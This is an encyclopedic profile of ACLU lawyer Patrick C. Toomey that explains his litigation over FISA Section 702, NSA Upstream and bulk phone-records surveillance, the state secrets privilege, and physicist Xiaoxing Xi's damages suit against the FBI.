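# Patrick C. Toomey: surveillance litigation and national security AI at the ACLU

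## Education, career and the law he works with

Patrick C. Toomey is a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US organisation that has defended civil liberties in courts and legislatures since 1920. He is deputy director of its National Security Project, which litigates and campaigns on surveillance, watchlists, detention and related government powers. The Project began as an informal working group after the attacks of September 2001, according to the ACLU (2025), and Hina Shamsi directs it. Toomey works on privacy and surveillance, racial and ethnic discrimination, and new technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI). He has taken part in lawsuits against the surveillance programs of US intelligence agencies and represented Asian American scientists whom the government wrongly investigated. Toomey (2023) wrote in *Statement of Patrick Toomey*, prepared for a Senate forum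 on AI, that he leads the ACLU's work on AI and national security.

### Training and posts

Toomey graduated from Harvard College and Yale Law School. He then clerked for Nancy Gertner, a federal trial judge in Massachusetts, and for Barrington D. Parker of the federal Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which hears appeals from New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Law clerks in the US usually spend about a year working for a judge, researching the law and helping to draft opinions.

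Before joining the ACLU, he worked at a New York law firm on criminal defence, regulatory defence and intellectual property. Neither his ACLU biography nor a shorter one at Just Security, a law and policy site, names the firm or dates any of these steps. The criminal defence work has the clearest connection to his later career, since much of his ACLU work concerns national security prosecutions.

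The biographies don't give the year he joined the ACLU either, or the date he became deputy director. Old bylines suggest that he probably moved from fellow to staff attorney in the autumn of 2013. On 30 September 2013 he published *It Sure Sounds Like the NSA Is Tracking Our Locations*, a blog post about the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. The ACLU of Texas, a state affiliate, lists that post under "Fellow" and his posts from 18 October 2013 to March 2015 under "Staff Attorney". ACLU sites may print an author's present title beside old articles, but neither of these is his present title, so the affiliate probably kept the original bylines.

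Toomey was still a staff attorney in May 2017, according to an ACLU press statement. In March 2021, Axios quoted him as a senior staff attorney in *ACLU to FOIA information about national security uses of AI*. A release of 21 February 2023, carried by the news site Common Dreams (2023), gives his title as deputy director, as does an earlier ACLU release about the same case. He was therefore promoted to deputy director between March 2021 and February 2023.

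He may have arrived at the ACLU before 2013, but the evidence for this is unreliable. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Cases for Patrick Christopher Toomey*, a page in a database of US lawsuits, lists him for the plaintiff in an ACLU case that ran from 2010 to 2012. It also lists him in several suits by Catholic dioceses and Christian colleges against the health secretary, for the church in New York and against it in Atlanta, with office addresses in Michigan, Oklahoma and Wyoming. The page evidently combines his cases with those of other lawyers. September 2013 is the earliest date at which a contemporary document places him at the ACLU.

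### Section 702 and Americans' messages

Much of his litigation concerns the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on surveillance for foreign intelligence. FISA's original procedure is similar to the one for an ordinary wiretap. The government must show a special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target uses the line or account the government wants to monitor. A judge reviews each target but hears only the government's side.

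Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removes the judge from that step. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the process. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification, with procedures for choosing targets, limiting what agencies keep about Americans and searching what they have collected. The court reviews those procedures and can approve them for up to a year. While the approval lasts, the agencies choose the targets themselves and can order US communications companies to help. A target must be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad, but need not be a spy, a terrorist or a suspect in any crime. The purpose must be to collect foreign intelligence.

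If a woman in Chicago emails a former colleague in Istanbul whom the NSA has targeted because he knows people in a foreign ministry, the NSA gets her emails to him too. No official suspected her of anything or asked a judge about her. This is usually called incidental collection, though it is more common than the term suggests. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), and targets tend to write to many other people. The digital rights group EFF (2026) describes the collection of Americans' emails, messages and calls as routine.

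Most of the argument in Congress is about a second step. Once her emails are in the government's databases, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search for them by her name or address without a warrant. By the FBI's own count, such searches of Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into law in 2024. FBI staff still approve the searches, but civil liberties groups want a judge to do it.

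The NSA has also used Section 702 as the legal basis for Upstream surveillance, in which it collects communications as they cross the internet's main cables. The Chicago example works differently under Upstream, because the NSA has to search passing traffic to find what it wants. In a March 2015 post carried by the ACLU of Texas, Toomey told readers that the NSA copies and searches every email they send overseas, and that it may keep the ones it finds relevant for three years or longer. He was writing as an advocate to announce a lawsuit over the program, and how much traffic the NSA copies became one of the disputed questions in that suit.

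Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 and is, for now, no longer law. Collection has continued because the court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March and the law lets existing orders run to their end, which is 17 March 2027 according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. After that, without a new law, the agencies would generally have to go back to individual court orders. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported in November on an effort to revive the program through the annual defence bill. The government makes a serious case for renewal, saying that more than 60 percent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 information and that delay endangers people at home and troops abroad. A warrant rule for searches of Americans' data would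 not change the targeting of foreigners, so the two sides are partly arguing about different things.

### Getting a secret program into court

To sue in federal court, a person must have standing, which means a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and the court can do something about. Believing that the government is breaking the law isn't enough. If a city bulldozes your fence, you can sue, but a neighbour who merely disapproves can't. The rule has a decent purpose, which is to keep judges to real disputes and leave general complaints about policy to elections.

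The rule is hard to satisfy when surveillance is secret. The woman in Chicago can prove that she writes to Istanbul and that Section 702 exists, but not that the NSA took her emails, because the list of targets is secret and nobody notifies her. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, lawyers, journalists and human rights groups with contacts abroad challenged Section 702 on the ground that the government was very likely to intercept their communications. The Supreme Court ruled five to four in 2013 that they could not sue, because likelihood was not enough. On that reasoning, greater secrecy about whose communications are intercepted leaves fewer people able to sue.

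Criminal defendants are better placed to know whether they were surveilled, because FISA requires the government to tell them when it intends to use evidence from such surveillance against them. For years the Justice Department did not give this notice for Section 702 surveillance, and one of Toomey's first posts as a staff attorney, in October 2013, was about its decision to start giving it. Even with notice, defence lawyers have hardly ever seen the government's applications to the surveillance court, so they must argue that a search was illegal without knowing exactly what it involved.

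Plaintiffs in a civil suit who do find evidence of an injury may then face the state secrets privilege, the government's power to keep evidence out of a lawsuit because disclosure would harm national security. Sometimes the privilege excludes only a document or a witness and the case continues without it, but it can also end the case. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA over Upstream, with the ACLU among its lawyers. The NSA said it would have to reveal secrets to defend itself, and the trial court and the appeals court both held that the suit could not continue, according to EPIC's *Supreme Court Refuses to Hear Case Challenging NSA Surveillance* (2023). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, the Associated Press reported in *Supreme Court won't revive lawsuit over NSA surveillance* (2023).

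In the ACLU release that asked the Supreme Court to step in, Toomey objected that Upstream is not a secret because the government has described it publicly. The government has disclosed the outline, but its answer in cases like this is that the details still matter, because an agency that has admitted to tapping internet cables has not said which ones, and a trial over whether it copied one organisation's traffic could force it to. The main disagreement is over what a court should do in that situation. It could review the secret evidence in private and rule on the program, or it could close the case and leave a possibly unlawful program running. Neither option is attractive, but only the first produces a ruling on whether the surveillance was legal.

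The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) is much easier to use. Anyone may request records from a federal agency, and the agency has twenty working days to respond. If it refuses or misses the deadline, the requester can ask a federal court to order the agency to search its files and hand over whatever the law doesn't protect from disclosure. Standing is seldom a problem because being refused the records is enough of an injury, so the requester doesn't have to show that anyone spied on them.

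In February 2023, for example, the ACLU sued the NSA, the Central Intelligence Agency, the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which had not answered its requests for information about Section 702, a law due to expire at the end of that year. Common Dreams quoted Toomey arguing that Americans should know how the government wants to use these powers before Congress votes on them. This was also the method's weakness, since records are much less useful after the vote. The twenty-day limit puts little pressure on an intelligence agency. In a later suit over the NSA's use of AI, the ACLU complained that the deadline had passed and it had not received any records.

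Secrecy also affects FOIA cases, but at a later stage. The Act exempts properly classified information, so an agency may release a report with most of its pages blacked out, or decline to confirm that a record exists. The records that agencies do release usually describe programs and rules, so the woman in Chicago might learn how the FBI searches the database, but almost certainly not whether it had searched for her.

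### What a lawyer's name on a case means

Cases like these have large teams, often from several organisations, and Toomey has had different roles in them. Counsel of record are the lawyers who have formally entered a case for one of the parties. Their names go on the filings, and the court sends them its orders. In the lower courts a party may have half a dozen of them, but the Supreme Court uses the term for one lead lawyer on each filing. Arguing counsel is the lawyer who answers the judges' questions at the hearing, and each side normally has one. A lawyer can be counsel of record for years and write much of the briefing without ever arguing the case.

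Amicus counsel file amicus briefs on behalf of people or groups who are not parties to a case but want to inform the court. For example, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers filed one supporting the plaintiffs when *Clapper v. Amnesty* was before the Supreme Court (NACDL, *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, 2012). The association had no client in the case, and the Court was free to ignore its brief.

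The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists Toomey in all these roles except arguing counsel, which it doesn't track. Its surveillance entries, unlike those about dioceses, fit his known work and give a New York address. They list him on the plaintiffs' side in *Wikimedia*, on the defence side in the prosecutions of Jamshid Muhtorov and Basaaly Moalin, and among amicus counsel in the prosecution of Mohamed Mohamud. He was also one of the ACLU's lawyers in *ACLU v. Clapper*, the challenge to the bulk collection of Americans' phone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The ACLU won that appeal in 2015, in the court where he had once clerked. Toomey's colleague Alex Abdo argued it, according to a Federalist Society biography.

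## Court challenges to government surveillance

### The phone records case

In June 2013 the Guardian published a secret court order, leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that required a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA its customers' call records every day. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The ACLU, one of those customers, filed *ACLU v. Clapper* within a week.

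Less than four months before the leak, the plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty* had lost because they could only speculate that the government would intercept their communications. The ACLU could point to the leaked order to show that the NSA had its records. The government objected that nobody could show an analyst had looked at them, but the Second Circuit held that collecting the records was enough of an injury for the ACLU to sue.

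Section 215 let the government demand business records relevant to an authorised investigation. Officials argued that everyone's call records met that test because investigators needed the whole collection to find the few links that mattered. The trial judge, William Pauley, accepted this in December 2013, but the Second Circuit unanimously reversed him in May 2015. Judge Gerard Lynch reasoned that records must be relevant to a particular investigation, but the NSA was storing them for investigations that might never happen. The government's reading would also have covered everyone's bank and medical records, and the judges would not assume that Congress had approved such broad collection without saying so clearly.

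The judges decided only what the statute meant, not whether the program was constitutional. They also didn't order the NSA to stop, because Section 215 was about to expire and Congress was already debating what to do. In June 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended bulk collection after a six-month transition and left the records with the phone companies. In October the court refused to halt the program before the transition ended. The ruling probably helped the reformers, but they had already been working for two years when it came.

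### Wikimedia v. NSA

Wikimedia and eight other organisations, including Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and The Nation magazine, sued over Upstream in March 2015. They asked the court to declare that the program violated the First and Fourth Amendments, to stop it, and to order the NSA to delete whatever it had collected from them.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit gave a useful public account of how Upstream works in *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency/Central Security Service* (2021), the opinion that ended the case on appeal. The NSA chooses a target and lists the email addresses or phone numbers that person uses, which it calls selectors. Names and keywords such as "bomb" can't be selectors. Telecommunications companies must then help the NSA find messages to or from those selectors as they cross the internet's main cables. Equipment filters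 out wholly domestic traffic, scans the rest and puts the matches into government databases. Until 2017 the NSA also collected messages between other people that contained a selector.

Most Section 702 collection comes through PRISM, in which the NSA gives selectors to internet companies and they hand over the matching accounts' messages. Upstream is the smaller part, but it still collected about 85.3 million internet transactions a year as of 2021, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programs (cited in Goitein, 2026, *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*). A transaction can contain several messages.

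Wikimedia objected to the scanning. If the NSA copies everything on a cable to search it, it copies the messages of everyone whose traffic uses that cable, whether or not they match what it is searching for. Wikimedia argued that its communications cross every cable carrying internet traffic into and out of the United States, that the NSA monitors at least one of those cables, and that the NSA copies all the international text traffic on a cable it monitors. If all three claims are true, the NSA has certainly copied some of Wikimedia's messages. The plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty* had lacked that certainty about their own communications.

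Judge T. S. Ellis dismissed the suit in 2015, but the Fourth Circuit revived it for Wikimedia alone in 2017. The other eight plaintiffs had claimed that the NSA must be copying substantially all text communications entering or leaving the country to achieve its goals. The court found too few facts to support this claim, though it did not find the claim false. Toomey's 2015 post announcing the lawsuit was much closer to this claim than to the narrower one that survived.

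Wikimedia now had to produce evidence. When it asked the NSA for some, Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, invoked the state secrets privilege over seven categories of information, including whose communications Upstream touches, how it operates and where. He did confirm that the NSA was monitoring at least one circuit carrying international internet traffic. Wikimedia then asked Ellis to examine the secret material in private, under a FISA procedure for people whom the government has surveilled. Ellis refused because Wikimedia hadn't yet proved that it was one of those people, although it needed the material to prove this.

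That left the two sides' experts to argue from public information. Henning Schulzrinne, for the government, had no inside knowledge of Upstream, but said the NSA could in theory program a router to copy traffic only from chosen addresses and so avoid Wikimedia entirely. Scott Bradner, for Wikimedia, agreed that this was possible but thought it a strange way to run the program. It would ignore most of the internet, burden the telecom company's routers, and require the company either to install an NSA device at the core of its network or to learn what the NSA was filtering for. He thought the NSA more likely copied everything on a cable with something like an optical splitter, which diverts part of the light, and then filtered the copy. Ellis rejected that opinion as speculation. In 2019 he dismissed the case again, holding that Wikimedia hadn't shown that the NSA had to copy everything, and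 that even if Wikimedia had shown this, the state secrets privilege would have ended the suit.

Toomey argued the appeal for Wikimedia in the Fourth Circuit on 12 March 2021. The court's opinion also lists colleagues from the ACLU, its Maryland affiliate, the Knight First Amendment Institute and the law firm Cooley on the brief. His own role is clearer in this case than in the others in this section.

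He won on standing. The best evidence was a sentence in a declassified 2011 opinion of the surveillance court, which recorded the government's concession that the NSA "will acquire" a domestic message about a target if it travels over an international internet link the NSA is monitoring. Judge Albert Diaz reasoned that the NSA could be sure of catching any such message only if it was copying everything on the link. The government replied that the meaning of "international Internet link" was classified. Diaz wrote that even if the phrase could be code for anything "from a chihuahua to a chandelier", the sensible reading was a cable between countries. Wikimedia had also pointed to a fall in readers of certain Wikipedia pages, but the judges couldn't trace that to Upstream.

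Toomey lost because of the state secrets privilege. His side argued that Congress had replaced the privilege with FISA's procedure for private review, but Diaz read that procedure as applying only when the government wants to use surveillance evidence against someone, which it did not want to do here. He also reasoned that the NSA could effectively rebut the claim that it copies everything on a cable only by explaining what it copies and where, which was secret. He thought it would be unjust to let Wikimedia present its evidence when the government could not respond. A judge could not review the secret evidence in private either, because a court must exclude information from the case entirely once it accepts that the information is a state secret.

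Judge Diana Gribbon Motz agreed with Diaz about standing but disagreed with almost all of the rest of his opinion. She pointed out that the government had actually offered two defences: that it might not monitor any international cable, and that it might filter traffic before copying it. Diaz himself had found that public disclosures contradicted the first. On the second, she argued that a judge could privately check whether the NSA filtered first without learning its targets, its locations or which companies helped. She wondered whether any electronic surveillance suit could ever reach a decision on the merits if vague claims and far-fetched hypotheticals were enough to end a case.

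Motz seems right that a limited private review by a judge was worth trying, since Wikimedia had already conceded that it didn't need the most sensitive facts. Diaz replied that the defences were hypothetical only because the real ones were secret. This explains the government's use of hypothetical defences without showing why a judge couldn't examine the real ones in private.

The third judge, Allison Rushing, agreed with Diaz about the FISA procedure and accepted the government's use of the privilege to refuse Wikimedia's requests for evidence. But she thought Wikimedia lacked standing and would have ended the case on that ground. So the suit failed by two votes to one, although only Diaz reasoned that secrecy required its dismissal.

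Motz had wanted to wait for the Supreme Court to decide *FBI v. Fazaga*, a case about an informant who recorded Muslims in California. In March 2022 the justices unanimously held that the FISA procedure does not displace the state secrets privilege, as Diaz had concluded. They didn't decide when the privilege should end a lawsuit. Wikimedia asked them to take up that question, and in February 2023 they declined without giving reasons. The case ended after eight years without a ruling on whether Upstream is constitutional.

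### Defendants who received notice

In *Clapper v. Amnesty*, the government assured the Supreme Court that Section 702 could still be challenged if the Court turned the plaintiffs away, because prosecutors would notify defendants, who could then object. But prosecutors were not notifying them. Toomey and Jameel Jaffer, then his colleague at the ACLU, wrote about this in a December 2013 article for The Nation, *How the Government Misled the Supreme Court on Warrantless Wiretapping*. Years later, when Toomey argued *Wikimedia*, the government told the judges that it had "redoubled its efforts" to give notice since admitting its error in 2013.

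Jamshid Muhtorov, a refugee from Uzbekistan living in Colorado, was the first defendant to receive that notice. The government accused him of supporting the Islamic Jihad Union, a terrorist group. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists Toomey among his defence lawyers, who also included federal public defenders. The defence asked the court to throw out the evidence obtained under Section 702. The trial judge refused in 2015, and a jury convicted Muhtorov in 2018.

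The federal appeals court in Denver upheld Muhtorov's conviction in 2021 by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the government needs no warrant to target a foreigner abroad, even if the foreigner is writing to somebody in Colorado. An ordinary wiretap similarly picks up everyone who calls the suspect. The defence had also challenged the later searches of Section 702 databases for Americans' messages. The majority did not rule on those searches because it concluded from the classified file that none had produced the trial evidence. Muhtorov's lawyers could not check this because they couldn't see the file.

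Basaaly Moalin's case concerned the phone records program. In 2013, a jury convicted Moalin, a taxi driver in San Diego, and three other Somali immigrants of sending or conspiring to send a total of $10,900 to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group. Moalin's lawyers learned that the program had played a part after the Snowden leak, when officials defended bulk collection before Congress by crediting it with finding him. Joshua Dratel led the defence team, which included Toomey.

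In September 2020 the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the bulk collection had violated FISA and may well have been unconstitutional. It upheld the convictions, however, because the phone records had not tainted the wiretap evidence the jury heard. Moalin's case had been the government's best-known example of the program's value, but the judges said that officials' public statements about the program's importance to the case did not match the classified record.

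*United States v. Hasbajrami*, in which the Clearinghouse does not list Toomey, produced a stronger ruling on database searches. Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident, had pleaded guilty to supporting terrorism before the government told him about its Section 702 surveillance. In 2019 the Second Circuit held that collecting his emails with foreign targets was lawful, but that searching the database for them later was a separate act that the Fourth Amendment might restrict. The case went back to a trial judge, who held in a ruling released in January 2025 that the searches had needed a warrant. She still admitted the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith under the rules of the time.

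None of these three men got surveillance evidence excluded, and neither did Mohamed Mohamud, who was convicted of trying to bomb a Christmas tree ceremony in Oregon. Toomey was amicus counsel in Mohamud's case. Criminal defendants do get a judge who reads the secret file and rules on the law, which Wikimedia never got. But prosecutors choose the cases, which tend to involve frightening charges and strong evidence. A judge who thinks the surveillance was unlawful then has to consider letting a convicted terrorist go free, and can usually decide the case on narrower grounds instead.

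### Asking the secret court to publish

Snowden's leak also revealed that the surveillance court had been interpreting the law in opinions the public couldn't read. FOIA requests for those opinions go to an agency, but in June 2013 the ACLU, its Washington affiliate and a Yale Law School clinic asked the court itself to publish its opinions on Section 215. They argued that the First Amendment gives the public a right to see what courts decide, except for passages that are properly secret. The Clearinghouse lists Toomey as an attorney on the ACLU's side.

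In response to the first motion, the court ordered the government in September 2013 to review certain opinions for release. A second motion, filed that November and again listing Toomey, asked for the opinions on bulk collection generally. One judge dismissed it in 2017 for lack of standing, but the full court reversed her by six votes to five, and a review court agreed in 2018 that the ACLU had standing to seek the opinions. In 2016, the ACLU had also filed a third motion, for every opinion containing a novel or significant interpretation of the law. The Clearinghouse lists Toomey only as an "other participant" in that one.

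In 2020 the surveillance courts ruled that Congress had given them no power to hear such requests from the public. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2021, with Justices Neil Gorsuch and Sonia Sotomayor dissenting.

Congress had done more in the meantime by requiring the government, in the USA Freedom Act of 2015, to review the court's significant opinions for release. Several later opinions have become public, often months after they were issued and with passages blacked out. In an essay listed on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Patrick C. Toomey* page, Toomey and Jaffer claimed that even senior intelligence officials had come to accept arguments for openness that they once dismissed. That claim is fair with regard to publishing opinions, but the government still opposed the ACLU's motions.

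### Have the courts failed?

Toomey published *The Supreme Court Needs to Rein In the Surveillance State* in The Nation on 23 February 2023, the week the Supreme Court declined to hear Wikimedia's case. He argued that if new technology leads to a surveillance state, it will be partly because courts failed in their constitutional duty to check the executive. He and Abdo have made a similar argument about the use of the state secrets privilege to shield the NSA. Donohue (2023) shares their concern, warning in *Surveillance, State Secrets, and the Future of Constitutional Rights* that the government's expanding use of the privilege could leave nobody able to challenge illegal surveillance.

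The judges who ruled against him would say they are following a division of labour designed by Congress. Diaz pointed out that the surveillance court reviews the Section 702 procedures for compliance with the Fourth Amendment, and that judges examine claims of privilege sceptically. He cited *ACLU v. Clapper* as a surveillance case in which the government never invoked the privilege. He accepted that the privilege is unfair to individual plaintiffs, as it is in every state secrets case, but in his view the country's security can justify that unfairness.

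Toomey's criticism fits *Wikimedia* well. It fits the phone records cases less well, since two appeals courts found that program unlawful, and in Muhtorov's case the judges considered the constitutional question and disagreed with him. His argument is stronger on timing, because a system of review that depends on leaks is not a very good one. The phone records program ran for years with the surveillance court's approval, and no other court ruled against it until after Edward Snowden leaked the order.

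The surveillance court's supervision also has a mixed record. Goitein, of the Brennan Center for Justice, which wants a warrant rule, told the Senate in January 2026 that the FBI never complied with a warrant requirement in force from 2018 to 2024. The requirement applied when the FBI wanted to read Americans' Section 702 data in a small class of criminal investigations. Goitein acknowledged that violations appear to have become less common since Congress tightened the rules in 2024. But the FBI failed to track searches it made by one method, so nobody knows how many it made that way or how many broke the rules.

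Supporters of the program have real arguments too. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, calls Section 702 the country's most important and most rigorously overseen foreign intelligence tool. His office's March statement counted 56 reforms in the 2024 law and said there had been no evidence of intentional abuse since, though that can't cover searches that nobody recorded (Office of Rep. Jim Himes, 2026). The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes the military's Joint Chiefs, who share the government's worry about troops abroad. Those are good reasons to keep watching foreign targets, which a warrant rule for Americans' data would still allow.

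### Section 702 after the lapse

No court has struck down Section 702, so its future has been up to Congress, which let it expire in June. The day before the deadline, the House failed to pass a short extension and left for a recess, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported. President Trump had just chosen Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to run the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily, and according to Sledge, Democratic support for renewal collapsed. EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026) puts more of the blame on congressional leaders for refusing to allow votes on privacy reforms that members of both parties wanted.

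According to the Congressional Research Service, companies must still obey the orders they have received, and still have legal protection when they do, until the surveillance court's existing certification expires. They can challenge those orders before the court. In June, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill any gap. One bill before Congress would restore Section 702 unchanged, and another would require a warrant to search Americans' data.

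The November elections made the timing important because Democrats will take over both chambers in January, and privacy advocates expect the new Congress to be more willing to require warrants. Among Democrats, Himes and Senator Mark Warner want to renew the law before then, while Senator Ron Wyden opposes doing so without major reforms. On 12 November the ACLU joined a letter urging leaders to keep Section 702 out of the annual defence bill, as Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced. As of 18 November negotiators from the two chambers had not decided whether to include it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

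## Defending people wrongly investigated

Unlike Wikimedia, which had to infer that the government was copying its messages, Xiaoxing Xi knew that the government had read his emails, because prosecutors used them to charge him with a crime. Xi is a physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia and an expert on thin films of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. He and his wife Qi Li, also a physicist, moved to the United States from China in 1989, and he became a US citizen. On 21 May 2015, armed FBI agents arrested him at home and held his wife and daughters at gunpoint. The government dropped the case that September. Xi has been suing for damages since 2017, and Toomey is one of his lawyers.

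### The case against Xi

The charges concerned a "pocket heater", a device for making thin films of a particular superconductor. Xi had leased one from an American company in 2006 and agreed not to copy it or pass it on. A grand jury indicted him on four counts of wire fraud over four emails that allegedly shared this "revolutionary" technology with colleagues in China. He faced 80 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to the ACLU.

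The emails were about a different heater, which Xi had invented himself. In a 2021 article, Toomey and Ashley Gorski, an ACLU colleague who also represents Xi, wrote that Xi and his defence lawyers explained this to prosecutors. Prosecutors also learned that the pocket heater's design had been public since a conference in 2003. They told the court only that "additional information" had come to their attention.

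Xi blames Andrew Haugen, the agent in the FBI's Chinese counterintelligence unit who led the investigation. He alleges that the pocket heater's inventor told Haugen before the indictment that the emails had nothing to do with the device, and that Haugen told prosecutors the opposite. The Standard's *Scientist seeks damages from FBI* reported that the government's lawyers say there was probable cause to indict Xi. Courthouse News reported that they also deny that Haugen fabricated anything. The judges who have ruled so far had to assume that Xi's allegations were true, so they haven't decided who is right.

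The suit is also about surveillance. During the prosecution, the government revealed that it had monitored Xi under FISA court orders. He alleges that it also collected his messages without a court order, under Section 702 and Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering. The evidence for this is more circumstantial and rests on Xi's regular messages to Chinese scientists and the government's reported large-scale spying on Chinese universities, according to the ACLU's *Xi v. United States*.

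Xi first sued with lawyers from a Philadelphia civil rights firm. The ACLU joined in October 2017, when the court admitted Toomey to the case, and the family then added the heads of the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department as defendants. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Xi v. Haugen* shows that Toomey filed the family's reply when the three officials moved to dismiss the claims against them. Susan Lin, from the Philadelphia firm, filed the reply on the damages claims, and her colleague David Rudovsky argued the appeal. Toomey probably worked mainly on the surveillance claim in the trial court, although a docket doesn't show who wrote each filing.

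### Suing an agent or the government

Congress lets people sue state and local police for violating their constitutional rights, but it has passed no general equivalent for federal agents. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court let a man sue federal narcotics agents who had searched his home and arrested him without a warrant. The Court allowed two more kinds of suit by 1980 and has refused every extension since. Steve Vladeck, a law professor who represented the family in one of those later cases, argues that the Court has left victims of egregious violations with no remedy (Vladeck, in *The Trump Administration Goes After Bivens*). Even when such a suit is possible, an agent has qualified immunity unless the right he violated was "clearly established" at the time.

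The alternative is to sue the government itself under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which covers wrongs such as malicious prosecution. But the Act keeps the government immune when its employees use discretion of the kind their jobs require, which usually includes deciding whom to investigate.

In 2021 the trial judge, R. Barclay Surrick, relied on all these rules to dismiss nine of the family's ten claims. He held, for example, that Xi had no clearly established right to have an expert check the technical evidence before his arrest. He left the surveillance claim for a later ruling, as the ACLU's *Federal Court Dismisses Claims in Chinese American Professor's Lawsuit* reported.

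The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed in May 2023 that Xi couldn't sue Haugen. Xi had argued that his arrest closely resembled the one in *Bivens*, in which agents had also handcuffed a man in front of his family. In *Xi v. Haugen*, Judge Krause (2023) answered that Xi's complaint was really about false statements used to build a case, and that Haugen worked in counterintelligence. She thought agents in that field might hesitate over necessary decisions if they feared paying damages, and that judges were badly placed to weigh the effects on national security. Xi objected that he had never been a threat, but Krause replied that the question was whether courts should allow such suits against counterintelligence agents at all.

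She also noted that Congress had provided other remedies. People unjustly convicted and imprisoned can claim compensation, and defendants who win can recover legal costs if the prosecution was vexatious, frivolous or in bad faith. Xi couldn't claim that compensation because prosecutors had dropped his case before trial. His claim would have been stronger if the mistake had come out after he was convicted and imprisoned. Krause treated this gap as a choice by Congress that judges should not correct.

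The family did better against the government. Krause explained that the "clearly established" rule exists because it would be unfair to make individual officers pay for breaking rules they couldn't have known about. That concern doesn't apply under the Tort Claims Act, because the government pays. She reasoned that no official has discretion to violate the Constitution, and that the family only had to plausibly allege a violation.

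Xi still had to overcome the grand jury's indictment and the judge-approved warrants, which courts normally presume to rest on probable cause. He did so by listing at least seven times Haugen had allegedly given false information knowingly or recklessly. One of those times, Haugen accused him of scheming to obtain the pocket heater technology before it existed.

Judge Stephanos Bibas agreed with Krause but urged the Supreme Court to revisit the rule on discretion, because lower courts were reaching opposite results on similar facts. He suggested that judges look at the general kind of work an official was doing. His approach might be simpler, but it could hurt people like Xi if judges treated all investigation of suspects as discretionary. The Supreme Court has since revived another suit under the Act, over a 2017 FBI raid on the wrong house, according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *SCOTUS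 revives tort claims over FBI search of wrong house*.

After the Third Circuit's ruling, Toomey said he was thrilled that the family would "finally have their day in court". The judge issued a protective order in December 2024, which usually means the two sides are exchanging confidential evidence, and set new deadlines in April 2026. In June 2026, eleven years after the arrest, neither side had won, no damages had been awarded, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing.

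### Was it discrimination?

When the ACLU joined the case, Toomey said that the FBI's conduct suggested it was targeting Chinese Americans because of their race or ethnicity, and that the Constitution required a remedy (Government Executive's *The ACLU Says the FBI is Accusing Chinese-American Scientists of Espionage* (2017)). The ACLU pointed to three prosecutions of Chinese American scientists that the government had dropped before trial within ten months: those of Xi; Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist; and Guoqing Cao and Shuyu Li, biologists at the drug company Eli Lilly.

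The courts rejected this part of Xi's suit. Surrick wrote that if race had been a factor, it came from the executive branch's counterintelligence policy. Toomey and Gorski replied that this was a reason to condemn the policy, not to excuse it. They were right, but Xi was suing Haugen and had to show that Haugen himself had meant to discriminate. Krause found that Xi had only asserted this, without supporting facts. Haugen had no known connection to the other abandoned cases, and he might have had another motive for ignoring the evidence.

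Three failed cases in ten months are reason for suspicion, but they don't show how often the FBI investigated scientists of other backgrounds on equally weak evidence. A policy can also make agents more likely to suspect Chinese Americans without any agent intending to discriminate. That makes discrimination very hard to prove in a suit against one agent, even if Toomey is right about the pattern.

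In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to combat economic espionage. While Xi's appeal was pending, Toomey predicted that baseless prosecutions would continue until the Biden administration abandoned the initiative, according to the ACLU's *Chinese American Professor, Falsely Painted As A Spy For China, Moves Forward*. A judge had already acquitted Anming Hu, a University of Tennessee professor, in what Axios' *ACLU joins Chinese American scientist's lawsuit against U.S* (2021) described as the initiative's first prosecution. The department ended the initiative in 2022, but the cases against Xi and Chen had begun years before it started, so ending it could not have been a complete solution.

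Of the scientists' cases, Chen's had the clearest result, though Toomey's role in it, if any, is not documented. She worked for the National Weather Service in Ohio and had used a password shared by her whole office to view a database relevant to her work. Prosecutors charged her with unlawfully downloading data and lying to investigators, then dropped the charges in March 2015 after five months. The Commerce Department fired her anyway. An administrative judge ruled that she had suffered a "gross injustice", but the department appealed and put her on indefinite leave.

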